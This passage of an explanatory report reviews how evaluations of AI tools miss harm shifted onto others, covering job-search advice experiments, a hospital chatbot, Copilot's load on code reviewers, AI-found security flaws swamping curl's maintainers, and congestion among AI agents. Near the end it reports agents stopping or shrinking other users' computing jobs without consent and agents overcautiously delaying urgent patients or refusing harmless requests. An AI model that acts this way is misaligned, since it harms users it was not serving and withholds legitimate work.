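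If the help displaces people left out, their losses should grow as more of their competitors get it, but the researchers could not detect any difference between areas with low and high saturation. They suggest that the experiment may have lacked the statistical power to detect one. Other results are more consistent with displacement, since the losses were larger where jobs were scarce, reaching 7.7 points in the most competitive markets, and where graduates competed mainly with other graduates. Elsewhere, some of the harm probably fell on less educated job seekers, whom the data didn't cover.

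*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) describes a Danish experiment with something closer to an AI product: personalized advice on the website that everyone on unemployment benefit had to visit each week. Some recipients saw how many vacancies there were in the occupations they had listed. Others saw alternative occupations, which a simple algorithm chose by counting where similar workers had recently found jobs. A third group saw both. The experiment covered 92,098 people in 98 municipalities. In ten municipalities nobody got advice, in 44 each person had a 60% chance of getting it, and in the other 44 the chance was 90%.

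The effect of the advice depended on how many local job seekers received it. Where fewer than half got advice, either type on its own raised working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5%. Where more than three-quarters got it, the gain disappeared. An ordinary comparison of people with and without advice hid this difference. It showed that after a year, the vacancy information had raised hours and earnings by only about 2%, and the other two versions had no significant effect.

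People with similar profiles had received similar advice, so they applied for the same jobs. Application data support this explanation. As saturation rose, people with advice moved into occupations with more applicants per vacancy, while people without it faced less competition. If anything, the people without advice earned slightly more as saturation rose.

In Denmark, the users of the tool harmed one another. An evaluator who checked only untreated people, as the French researchers did, would have missed this harm. A company that piloted the tool on a few users would have seen its largest benefit, and could then have rolled it out to everyone for no gain. In the Danish study's model, earnings rise by about 13% to 14% for a person who gets one type of advice when almost nobody else does.

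The evidence for the large gain is weaker than the sample size suggests. Because people also look for work outside their own municipality, Altmann and colleagues calculated each person's exposure from the home municipality and all those bordering it. The experiment assigned no municipality a saturation between 0% and 60%, so nearly everyone who got advice and had low exposure must have lived next to one of the ten municipalities assigned 0%. If those places were unusual, the estimate could be wrong. However, the researchers compared people who had been unemployed a year before the experiment and found no significant difference between places that later had low and high exposure.

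*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) describes a French experiment that tried to prevent congestion. The researchers worked with a public website that predicts which firms will hire, even if they haven't advertised. They emailed about 500,000 job seekers with links to particular firms and left 300,000 as a control group. They chose the recommendations with a model that penalised sending too many people to the same firm.

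The emails raised the rate at which people found short-term jobs by 1%. The effect was small mostly because few people acted on them. About 7% applied to a recommended firm, roughly one percentage point more than would have without the emails, and about one in 143 of the extra applications led to a job.

Behaghel and colleagues also randomly varied how many job seekers they sent to each firm. An application seemed less likely to succeed when a firm received more of them, but the estimate was imprecise because so few people had applied. An earlier 2022 analysis, *Encouraging and Directing Job Search*, was more optimistic about the net effect. It estimated that moving people out of overcrowded occupations helped those who stayed more than the added competition hurt job seekers in the other occupations. The 2024 version instead emphasizes better-targeted applications, so the claim that the system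 raised total employment is best treated as unconfirmed.

### A chatbot that patients used before seeing a doctor

Few experiments on generative AI have been designed to detect interference. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one that took place in June 2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. The researchers grouped patients by doctor and randomly selected 117 of 179 doctors. They offered a medical chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with those doctors, and to none of the patients who booked with the other 62.

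The chatbot usually warned about medicines and recommended tests freely. Among patients offered it, the share who left with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points and the share sent for a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points. A doctor who repeatedly sees such patients might start to treat everyone differently. To check, the researchers compared patients without the chatbot who saw the selected doctors with patients who saw the other 62 doctors. They found no significant difference in prescriptions, tests or return visits.

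This finding is reassuring only for light use. Only 17% of patients who could use the chatbot did so, and they made up about one in twelve of the selected doctors' online bookings. A third of the hospital's outpatients walked in without booking, so perhaps 6% of the people these doctors saw had consulted it. The Danish tool would also have looked harmless at that level of use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their finding applies at this level of exposure.

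The design also can't detect harm that affects patients of both sets of doctors equally. If the additional tests lengthened the laboratory queue, patients of all 179 doctors would have waited longer, and comparing the two sets would not reveal the delay. Detecting it would require a comparison with a second hospital.

### When the evaluator cannot vary the saturation

**Cluster randomization** randomly assigns whole groups to receive a treatment or not. It measures the total effect of treating everyone in a group, including any harm members do to one another. It can't separate the direct effect from the spillover, and it misses harm that crosses from one group to another.

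What a trial randomizes determines which spillovers it can detect. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) describes "interleaved" trials, in which each person makes many decisions and gets the algorithm's help on a randomly chosen subset. If a doctor learns something from the tool on one case and applies it to a later case without the tool, an interleaved trial counts that benefit in the control group. Randomizing doctors instead of cases avoids this.

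In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled routine chats (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). They still handled all other chats themselves. The routine chats became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. The chats that the AI never touched became 1.8% shorter, and customers rated them 0.091 points higher. The workers had been giving these chats more continuous attention.

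This is diffusion of benefits from one task to another. Only 5.8% of chats were routine enough for the AI. Weighted by volume, the lower ratings on those chats reduce the overall average by about 0.024 points, while the higher ratings on the rest raise it by about 0.086. The researchers' estimate for all chats together was not statistically significant, and customers rated only 17% of chats, so the results don't establish that service improved overall. But an evaluation limited to the AI's own chats would have recorded only a loss of quality. The design still leaves out effects on workers without the AI, whose work also changes if faster colleagues take more customers from a shared queue.

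**Distance bands** suit places that don't divide easily into groups. The evaluator treats some units at random, sorts the untreated ones into bands by their distance from the nearest treated unit, and uses the farthest band as the control. In the Bogotá policing experiment described earlier, Blattman and colleagues used bands of 0–250 metres, 250–500 metres and beyond 500 metres. For an AI tool, "distance" could be measured by how many nurses or patients two departments share.

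Random assignment doesn't spread units evenly over the bands. A department that shares staff with many others will be close to a treated one in almost any draw, and so will the departments around it. Nearby departments therefore move between bands together, which Blattman and colleagues call "fuzzy clustering", and standard formulas then overstate the precision of the estimates.

*Randomization inference* replaces those formulas. Suppose a hospital gives the tool to five of its ten clinics and finds a gap in waiting times between those five and the rest. There are 252 ways to choose five clinics from ten. If the tool had no effect on anyone, every clinic's waiting time would have been the same under any of these choices, so the hospital can recalculate the gap for each one from the same data. If only eight choices give a gap at least as large as the real one, a tool with no effect would produce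 a gap that large with probability 8 ÷ 252, or about 3%. With distance bands, the evaluator redraws the treated units, sorts everyone into bands again and recalculates the spillover. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) takes the same approach to two-stage experiments.

This corrects the measure of uncertainty but not the estimate. If busy central departments nearly always fall in the closest band, comparing that band with the farthest one partly compares busy departments with quiet ones. The evaluator has to weight each department by its chance of landing in its band, and leave out any that could never have been in the control band. The method still misses harm beyond the farthest band, which is a serious limit for software whose users can be anywhere.

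**Switching designs** turn a system on and off over time for everyone at once. If a hospital switches a tool on and off by day, all its patients are in the same condition on a given day, so patients with the tool can't affect patients without it that day. However, effects can carry over into the next day. Suppose the tool cuts waits from 60 minutes to 55 by putting off difficult appointments, which raises waits to 65 the next day, when the tool is off. The hospital would report that the tool cuts waits by 10 minutes, although it only moved waiting from one day to the next.

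Carryover can even make a good tool look harmful. If the tool clears a backlog, and waits are 58 minutes on the day it runs but 54 on the day after, comparing the two days suggests that it adds 4 minutes, although the average wait has fallen from 60 minutes to 56. *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) found in simulations that strong carryover between periods could reverse the direction of the estimated effect. Spillover between neighbouring areas shrank the estimate but did not reverse it at the strengths tested.

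The usual remedy for carryover is to discard the data from just after each switch. This works if the carryover is a nuisance, such as staff getting used to a new screen, but if it is displaced harm, the evaluator discards the evidence they were looking for. In the Brazilian roadblock study, violent crime rose in the six hours after police left, and discarding those hours would have hidden the rise. Longer periods between switches are safer, and so is a staggered rollout in which groups start using the tool on randomly chosen dates and keep it.

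**Before-and-after comparison by exposure** is the remaining option when the tool has already gone to whoever wanted it. The evaluator ranks neighbours by how exposed they were beforehand, such as the share of a department's nurse hours that came from the common pool, and checks whether outcomes have since worsened more for the most exposed than for the least exposed. If waits rise from 40 minutes to 46 in the most exposed departments and from 40 to 42 in the least exposed, the estimated spillover is 4 minutes.

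Gautier, Muller and colleagues used this approach on another Danish programme in *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*. After the programme began, job seekers in the participating regions who did not take part found work more slowly, relative to job seekers in other regions. The paper's economic model implied that extending the programme nationally would do more harm than good, although a standard cost-benefit calculation had favoured it.

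Like the formulas in the previous section, this comparison assumes that both kinds of neighbour would otherwise have changed in the same way. Another change at the same time can make the comparison misleading. Liu and colleagues note that US courts often adopted risk-scoring tools during wider reforms, so it is hard to tell whether the tool or the reform caused a fall in jail populations.

### How many people it takes

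An experiment that can detect a tool's benefit will often be far too small to detect its spillovers, for two reasons. One is that people in the same group resemble one another, so each additional person from a group adds less information. The *design effect* measures how many times larger the sample must be as a result:

*design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ*

Here *m* is the number of people per group and *ρ* (rho) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. With 50 users per group and a *ρ* of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. An experiment with 200 such groups has 10,000 users but only as much information as about 2,900 independent ones. Adding more groups helps much more than adding users to the same groups. With 500 users in each of the 200 groups, the experiment has 100,000 users but only as much information as about 3,900 independent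 ones.

The penalty applies when the evaluator compares groups, which is necessary to measure spillovers on untreated people. It largely disappears when the evaluator compares treated and untreated people within a group, because they share whatever makes the group unusual. A two-stage experiment therefore tends to measure the direct effect well but the spillover badly. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) offers a method for planning such experiments that accounts for both effects.

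The other reason is that harm can spread thinly over many neighbours, a problem the policing studies also had. Suppose 100 users of a tool each gain 1 unit of some benefit and 1,000 neighbours each lose 0.1 units, so the net effect is zero. Each neighbour's loss is a tenth the size of each user's gain, so detecting it takes about a hundred times as many people. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 unit and the design effect is 3.45, an evaluator needs about 5,400 neighbours and 5,400 controls for an 80% chance of detecting the loss.

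With only the 1,000 affected neighbours and 1,000 controls, the 95% margin of error on the loss is about 0.16 units per person, or 163 units in total. The evaluator would probably report "no significant spillover" even though the data could not rule out a loss larger than the whole gain. Reporting the margin of error on the total loss alongside the gain would be more honest.

Low take-up reduces statistical power further. If 17% of the people offered a tool use it, as in Sichuan, the average effect of the offer is about a sixth of the effect of use, and detecting it takes roughly 34 times as many people as it would if everyone used the tool. An evaluator can recover some power by using records from before the tool arrived to adjust for lasting differences between groups, and by including some groups where no one is treated and some where a large share of people are. An evaluator may also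 be able to pool data from many deployments of the same product, which is easier for a supplier than for any one customer.

None of these designs can detect a harm that nobody records. In Sichuan, the researchers counted prescriptions and also surveyed patients. In the survey, 84.5% of those offered the chatbot intended to follow their doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of the others. The gap is uncertain because only 13% of patients answered, but the researchers could not have found it from prescription records alone. The table below assumes that the evaluator measures the right outcome.

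| Where the harm moves | Design that can detect it | What would hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated people in the same group | Two-stage randomization, with some groups at 0% | An A/B test within one group |
| Other users of the same tool | Two-stage randomization, with low and high saturations | A small pilot |
| Nearby places or departments with no clear groups | Distance bands with randomization inference | Bands that are too narrow |
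| Other tasks done by the same person | Cluster randomization by worker, recording all their tasks | Randomizing individual tasks |
| Anyone who shares the system on the same day | Switching the whole system on and off | Switching it for only some of the people who share it |
| Later periods | Cluster randomization with a long follow-up | Rapid switching, or discarding data after each switch |
| Neighbours of a tool already in use | Before-and-after comparison by exposure | Another change that hits the exposed neighbours at the same time |

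## Work and costs shifted to people outside the evaluation

AI tools have made it much easier to write code, report a security flaw or draft a paper, but a person usually still has to check the result. If the tool's owner counts what people produce and ignores the time others spend checking it, the tool can look better than it is. Evidence of this in ordinary use is most extensive for software, where most changes leave a dated public record.

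### GitHub Copilot in open-source projects

Anyone can propose a change to open-source software, whose code is free to read and reuse. On GitHub, the website where many of these projects keep their code, a programmer saves each piece of work as a *commit* and submits one or more commits as a *pull request*. An experienced contributor reviews the request and may ask for changes before accepting it. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, suggests code as the programmer types. This makes writing code faster, but the same people still have to review it.

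*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect on those reviewers in projects owned by Microsoft, GitHub's parent company. In June 2021 GitHub released a limited preview of Copilot and endorsed it for only five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared projects written mainly in those five languages with projects in seven others, such as Java and C++, over the year before and the year after the release.

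Across 2,755 projects, the Copilot languages gained 17.7% more lines of code, 4.3% more pull requests and 4.1% more commits than the comparison predicted, though the rise in commits was significant only at the 10% level. The code also needed more correction, as programmers added 2.4% more commits after first submitting their pull requests, for a given number of pull requests. This gap did not exist before Copilot's release and tended to widen over the following year.

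The researchers then followed 1,699 people who had worked on more than three of the projects, and sorted them by how many commits they had made in the year before Copilot. They call the most active quarter core contributors and everyone else peripheral. Bold figures are significant at the 5% level:

| Activity before Copilot | Commits | Pull requests | Reviews of others' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | **+43.5%** | **+17.7%** | +1.0% |
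| Second quarter | **+11.8%** | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Most active quarter (core) | **−19.3%** | +6.7% | +6.5% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot let less experienced people produce more, and that core contributors gave up some of their own programming to check that work. Core contributors reviewed an estimated 6.5% more pull requests, or about ten more a year for someone who had reviewed 166. This estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 1% to a rise of 14%. The evidence is firmer that core contributors reviewed work in about 5% more projects than expected.

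The 19% fall in commits looks much better supported, but regression to the mean could also explain it. The researchers picked core contributors because they had made so many commits the year before. Contributors who had an unusually busy year would probably have slowed down the next year with or without Copilot, and those who had an unusually quiet year would have sped up. The commits column has this pattern. Comparing core contributors in the Copilot languages with core contributors in the other languages would deal with the problem, but the published equations seem to compare them with control contributors of every activity level.

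It's also unclear whether core contributors got less done. Xu and colleagues calculate that each one made about 164 fewer commits and nine fewer pull requests a year, but their own estimate for pull requests is a small, non-significant increase. Programmers also differ in how often they save their work as commits, so someone who did the same work in fewer, larger commits would appear less productive.

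The researchers also couldn't see which contributors had Copilot. Access to the preview was limited mainly to Microsoft and GitHub staff and to maintainers of popular projects who volunteered, so core contributors may well have been using it themselves. If they were, the change in their work mixes the effect of their own use with the effect of everyone else's. The two-stage experiments in the previous section would have separated these effects. Xu and colleagues cite work by Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) in which developers who got Copilot moved towards coding and away from managing projects. Both findings could be right if Copilot frees up a programmer's time but colleagues' use of it takes that time up again.

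Commits per project rose even with the core contributors' lower output included, so Copilot seems to have increased the overall volume of work. But that result averages percentage changes over projects, and a large percentage increase from a small base may add few commits. To make up for one core contributor's 164 lost commits, a member of the least active quarter whose output rose by 43.5% would already have to be making nearly 380 a year, which seems unlikely for someone in that group. The number of commits is also a poor measure of their value. Xu and colleagues did not measure hours worked, bugs that surfaced later or whether tired reviewers quit, and without that data nobody can tell whether the projects ended up better off.

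The study has a baseline and a control group, which most evidence on deployed tools lacks. Its results make it plausible that work shifted onto core contributors, but they do not establish it. The study also covers an early tool that completed lines of code. Coding agents now write whole pull requests, so the load on reviewers could be much larger.

### Security flaws found faster than people fix them

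In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to find security flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects and reports the flaws it finds to their *maintainers*, the people who look after the code, many of whom are volunteers.

Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed in early November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). This is the number most often quoted against the project. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without being marked fixed. VulnCheck adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months.

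These figures understate how many flaws maintainers have fixed. Anthropic (2026) separately counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, works out that the 217 are those marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger count was 421 when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked it in September, so maintainers had fixed about 200 more flaws by November, not 15. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which doesn't make its numbers wrong but may explain the tone.

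Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck, however, reads the 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

Even on Anthropic's more generous count, finding has outrun fixing. A message hosted by Openwall (2026), a computer security project, preserves the figures from May:

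| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

The share of reports fixed doubled, while the backlog tripled. Some of the backlog is the newest reports, which maintainers have had little time to deal with.

The 4,458 unfixed flaws were in the software before the scanning, just as the long waits at Clinic B might have existed for years, so they are not displaced harm. The scanning added the work of dealing with them, and curl shows that work in the most detail.

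curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. In September 2025 its security team of seven people was getting three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Daniel Stenberg leads the project. Thirteen months later, during one bad stretch, about ten arrived every day (Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of October 24, 2026 describes most of a week spent sorting through them). In a talk that month, Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, said that assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

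If a report takes half a working day on average, four a week would take two days of one person's time. Seventy a week would take 35 person-days, which is all seven people working full time. Better automatic fixes would be of limited help, because the slow part is working out whether the problem matters.

More accurate reports haven't reduced the curl team's work either. Early AI-written reports were often invented, including the functions they described, and curl stopped paying rewards for reports in early 2026. The reports are now mostly accurate. Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop* that this makes them harder for the team to dismiss, because some describe real dangers to users and paying customers expect secure releases.

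In November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's scanning service, which it had asked to join. The curl team judged that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 reports pointed to something worth fixing, but most were problems no user had ever run into.

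Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real measures something different from curl's rate, although VulnCheck treats curl's experience as a reason to doubt it. The 94.2% covers findings that outside security firms had checked for Anthropic, and it includes real bugs that a maintainer may decide not to fix. Curl's reports came through a service that lets maintainers do the checking.

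Of the 5,087 findings reported by November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 straight to maintainers without the outside check. Maintainers chose this by joining the service or asking for unchecked reports, and getting a report early has advantages. But their projects must now do checking that a security firm would otherwise have done. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

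Users have the most to gain, though they never see any of this. The security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year, more than any other group or person. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) judges that billions of people are more secure as a result. A single curl release in October came with 24 published vulnerabilities. Stenberg notes in *Daniel's week* of October 16, 2026 that one of the bugs it fixed could, after a long series of bad luck, have let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. By the maintainers' account, users benefited without doing anything, but nobody has shown that attacks through curl fell.

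VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. That could mean either that most of the flaws were never much use to attackers or that people fixed them in time.

The overloaded curl team may also have passed a small risk on to users, much as patients who give up on Clinic B might crowd the emergency department. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more volunteers can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix, which he calls unfortunate but unavoidable. More serious reports stay private.

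Companies that scan and repair their own products, by contrast, both pay for the extra checking and get the safer product, so they have a reason to look for only as many flaws as they can handle. One such company is the security firm Palo Alto Networks, which Anthropic says put out a release with more than five times as many patches as usual.

The curl data has a baseline but no control group. Stenberg thinks somebody else with an AI model would have found the 45 problems if Anthropic hadn't, so Anthropic isn't solely responsible for the load or the benefit. Publicity about curl may also have attracted people who would otherwise have tested something else. Anthropic could learn more by randomizing when each applicant project gets its first scan, then comparing repair times, attacks and maintainers' hours at scanned projects with those at projects still waiting.

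### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Moderators at arXiv, the free online archive where researchers post papers, often before journal review, have a similar problem. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects. From 1 October, arXiv let each person submit at most two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, its announcement of the limit, described it as a stopgap in response to AI.

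If AI saves an author a week of writing, the author benefits and a moderator has another paper to screen. It is unclear how much of the doubling AI caused, because there is a baseline but no comparable archive whose authors lack AI. If submissions would have grown by 10% a year anyway, they would have reached about 24,400 a month, and AI and other new causes would account for 79% of the rise. With growth of 20% a year, they would account for 56%. These growth rates are only examples, and AI would not account for all of the remaining share, since more researchers or new habits of posting early would also add papers.

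The number of papers is also a poor measure of the moderators' workload, because a paper with little substance might take two minutes to reject or start a week-long argument. Moderators' hours and the time papers wait for a decision would be better measures of the burden.

The limit itself can shift burdens. An author with three good papers in a month has to hold one back, whether or not AI was involved. On a joint paper, a co-author who hasn't used up the allowance could submit instead, which is close to what criminologists call tactical displacement. Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. That doesn't mean the limit failed, because the number might have been higher without it.

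### Medical scans and customer service

Software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue shifts waiting time directly from some patients to others. Suppose ten scans are waiting and each takes ten minutes to read. If the software moves the last scan to the front, that patient waits 90 minutes less and each of the other nine waits ten minutes more, so the total wait is unchanged. The new order is useful if the patient who was moved up has a stroke and the others have sore knees, but harmful if the software flagged that scan wrongly and one of the other nine has a bleed in the brain.

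The US Food and Drug Administration simulation described in the first section found this trade-off between patients with blocked arteries and patients with bleeds. The simulation had an ideal control, but it can't establish how a real department behaves. Radiologists might read a scan faster when software has already marked the suspicious spot, which would benefit everyone in the queue, or they might be interrupted so often that everyone is worse off.

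Hospital systems generally record when each scan was taken and read, so hospitals are well placed to measure how long patients wait when the software does not flag them. They should track these waits separately for each serious condition and compare them with waits at a hospital without the software.

The opposite happened in the Alibaba experiment from the previous section, which is the best-measured case outside software and publishing. Customers the AI agent served were worse off, while customers who had no contact with it benefited. The company chose the workers at random, so a difference in skill between the two groups probably doesn't explain the result. The main reason to doubt the result is that so few customers left a rating.

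Alibaba's case probably differs from curl's because of how the tools affected the people with the least time to spare. Alibaba's AI agent handled chats for a worker and needed only occasional help, while the flaw-finding tools gave curl's seven maintainers more to read. The same tool could either save time or take it up. If Alibaba's agent had needed correcting in every second chat, the workers' other customers might have had to wait.

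## AI agents that compete for shared resources

When many people use AI agents, each agent's choices can affect the people whom other agents serve. Suppose 50 agents each have one job to run for a user. A job always takes 60 minutes on a slow server, while on a fast server each job takes as many minutes as there are jobs on that server. If all 50 agents pick the fast server, each job takes 50 minutes, and no agent can finish sooner by switching alone. But if 20 of them moved to the slow server, the other 30 jobs would take 30 minutes each, and the average across all 50 jobs would fall from 50 minutes to 42.

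This is a congestion game, in which the value of a choice depends on how many others make it. The last agent to join the fast server saves its user ten minutes but adds one minute to each of the other 49 jobs, so the total delay to other people is nearly five times the time saved. A developer who tested the agent alone would see a job finish in one minute instead of 60. Testing it against a recording of a busy day would show the ten-minute saving but not the delay to others, because the recorded jobs couldn't slow down.

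Agents can also crowd a resource because they all reason alike, even when leaving it would be better for their own users. Most recent experiments involve this problem more than selfishness.

### Fifty drivers and one warning

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini commute on two identical roads for 60 simulated days. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times its share of the drivers, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Selfish choices do no damage in this game, because a driver who leaves the busier road saves time and also lowers the average trip time.

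Each agent saw its own last five trips. The researchers varied the daily message:

| Daily message | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
| The same tip plus a warning | 95 |

The one-sentence warning told agents that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. To avoid this congestion, about 96% of the agents used the other road, and the recommended road stayed nearly empty. With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, a driver on the crowded road takes 95 minutes and could cut that to 26 by being the only one to switch. Hardly any switched, and the jam persisted when the researchers extended the runs to 100 days. Drivers who chose by coin flip would have averaged 61 minutes.

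Trips were shortest on average when only some of the agents were warned. In groups of 20, the average trip was 71 minutes when every agent got yesterday's travel times, 65 when five got the tip and warning instead, and 95 when all 20 did. About 70% of the agents with travel times picked the emptier road, which is too many, while nearly all the warned agents avoided it, so a mixed group split almost evenly between the roads. A pilot that warned a quarter of the agents would have supported using a message that causes a jam when every agent gets it. The Danish job-search advice had a similar problem.

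The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting the GPT model reason before answering cut the average trip under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, jammed one road even when it got the tip without the warning.

### When people share the road

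Twelve groups of 20 people played the same game and averaged about 62 minutes, whether they got travel times or the tip and warning. Some people habitually followed the message and others habitually avoided the recommended road, which may have kept the roads balanced.

Ezaki and colleagues then ran 24 groups that mixed people with GPT agents, all with the tip and warning:

| Agents in a group of 20 | Agents' average trip | People's average trip | Group average |
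|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 66.5 | 57.2 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 80.2 | 43.5 | 71.0 |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. When five people drove with 15 agents, the people chose it 91% of the time. Compared with drivers in all-human groups that got the same message, each person saved about 18 minutes and each agent lost about 18, so the group lost an average of nine minutes per driver.

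Most of the harm therefore fell on the agents' own seats, while their neighbours gained. If those seats had belonged to real clients, the company supplying the agents could have found the harm in its own data. It would have missed the harm in a small pilot, because with five agents both kinds of driver did equally well. The group average of 71 minutes could also have misled the company, since it looks good compared with the 96 minutes that 20 agents averaged on their own. The comparison between the all-human and mixed groups is less certain because they played about two weeks apart.

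### Capacity that nobody uses

Agents can crowd a resource even when everything they know about it is correct. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, simulated 16 agents with one job each and two servers. Server A had failed and recovered and could take six jobs a round, but a delayed status report still listed it as down. Server B could take two. Better information helped at first. In one version, a 69-word description of how Server A might recover cut the share of deadlines that GPT-6 Luna agents missed from 61% to 7%.

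In another test, the final round had nine jobs left and room for eight, and every agent saw a record of a successful request at Server A. All nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose Server A, so six jobs finished, three failed and Server B went unused. Any one of the agents could have raised its chance of success from six in nine to certainty by choosing Server B. Three of the other four models did almost the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to choose Server B, the smaller server, and finished 4.9 jobs on average.

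Identical agents with identical information have no way to decide which of them should go elsewhere. The best they can do is randomize, choosing Server A about 74% of the time, which would finish 7.4 jobs on average. The researchers therefore gave each agent a random number, with no instructions about it. Groups of nine GPT-6.1 Sol agents finished 5.1 jobs on average when all nine saw the same number, and 7.25 when their numbers differed. The agents chose Server A almost equally often in the two conditions (160 and 158 times out of 216), so an evaluator who looked only at how often agents chose each server would have missed the difference in finished jobs.

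This remedy doesn't work for every model. Haiku kept choosing Server A whatever the numbers were, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained one.

Crowding also does no harm if there is enough room or time. If every agent picks Server A, the number of jobs lost is:

*min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)*

Here *n* is the number of waiting jobs, *h* the number of rounds left, and *a* and *b* the capacities of the two servers. With nine jobs and one round left, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. The loss is zero if two rounds are left or only six jobs are waiting. When Ezaki and colleagues varied the jobs, rounds and capacity, Haiku's losses matched the formula exactly.

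### One agent each, or one for everyone

The agents in those games couldn't talk to one another. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, let them exchange messages while doing more realistic work in four simulated settings. They compared teams in which every user had a separate agent with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. For two Claude models in three of the settings, the results were:

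| Shared resource | What the score measures | Opus 5: coordinator / team | Sonnet 5: coordinator / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Machines that test code before a release | Value of changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |

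In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Greed explains little of these failures. In the computing setting, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to 16. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. In the meal and travel setting, agents often placed the order before receiving any messages.

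GPT and Qwen agents directly harmed other users by stopping or shrinking their computing jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a developer who looked only at the total score would have had a reason to encourage it.

The gaps between teams and coordinators also depended on the set-up. When each patient gave all the urgent facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Terra's clinic teams did as well as its coordinator, at about 90%. Opus 5 teams did better in the clinic when their agents could not message each other. Three added instructions, including one never to send an urgent patient elsewhere, raised the clinic teams to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, above the coordinators' scores. This suggests that much of the clinic gap came from overly cautious booking rather than from having separate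 agents.

Paliskara and colleagues show that separate agents leave a group worse off than one shared agent would. They did not compare either arrangement with people doing the same work without AI, so the difference isn't evidence that the agents displace harm. A shared agent is also often impossible because the users may work for rival companies.

### When more capable agents help

Johnson (2026) argues in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that whether better models solve these problems depends on the ratio of capacity to population. Seven agents, built on small, old language models such as GPT-2, competed for between one and six places. When there were places for fewer than about half of them, agents that flipped weighted coins overloaded the system least. With more places than that, agents that learned from experience almost never overloaded it. In the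 version where agents could also sense one another, they tended to split into two groups of three and a single agent, and each group acted together, which overloads a system with two places but not one with four.

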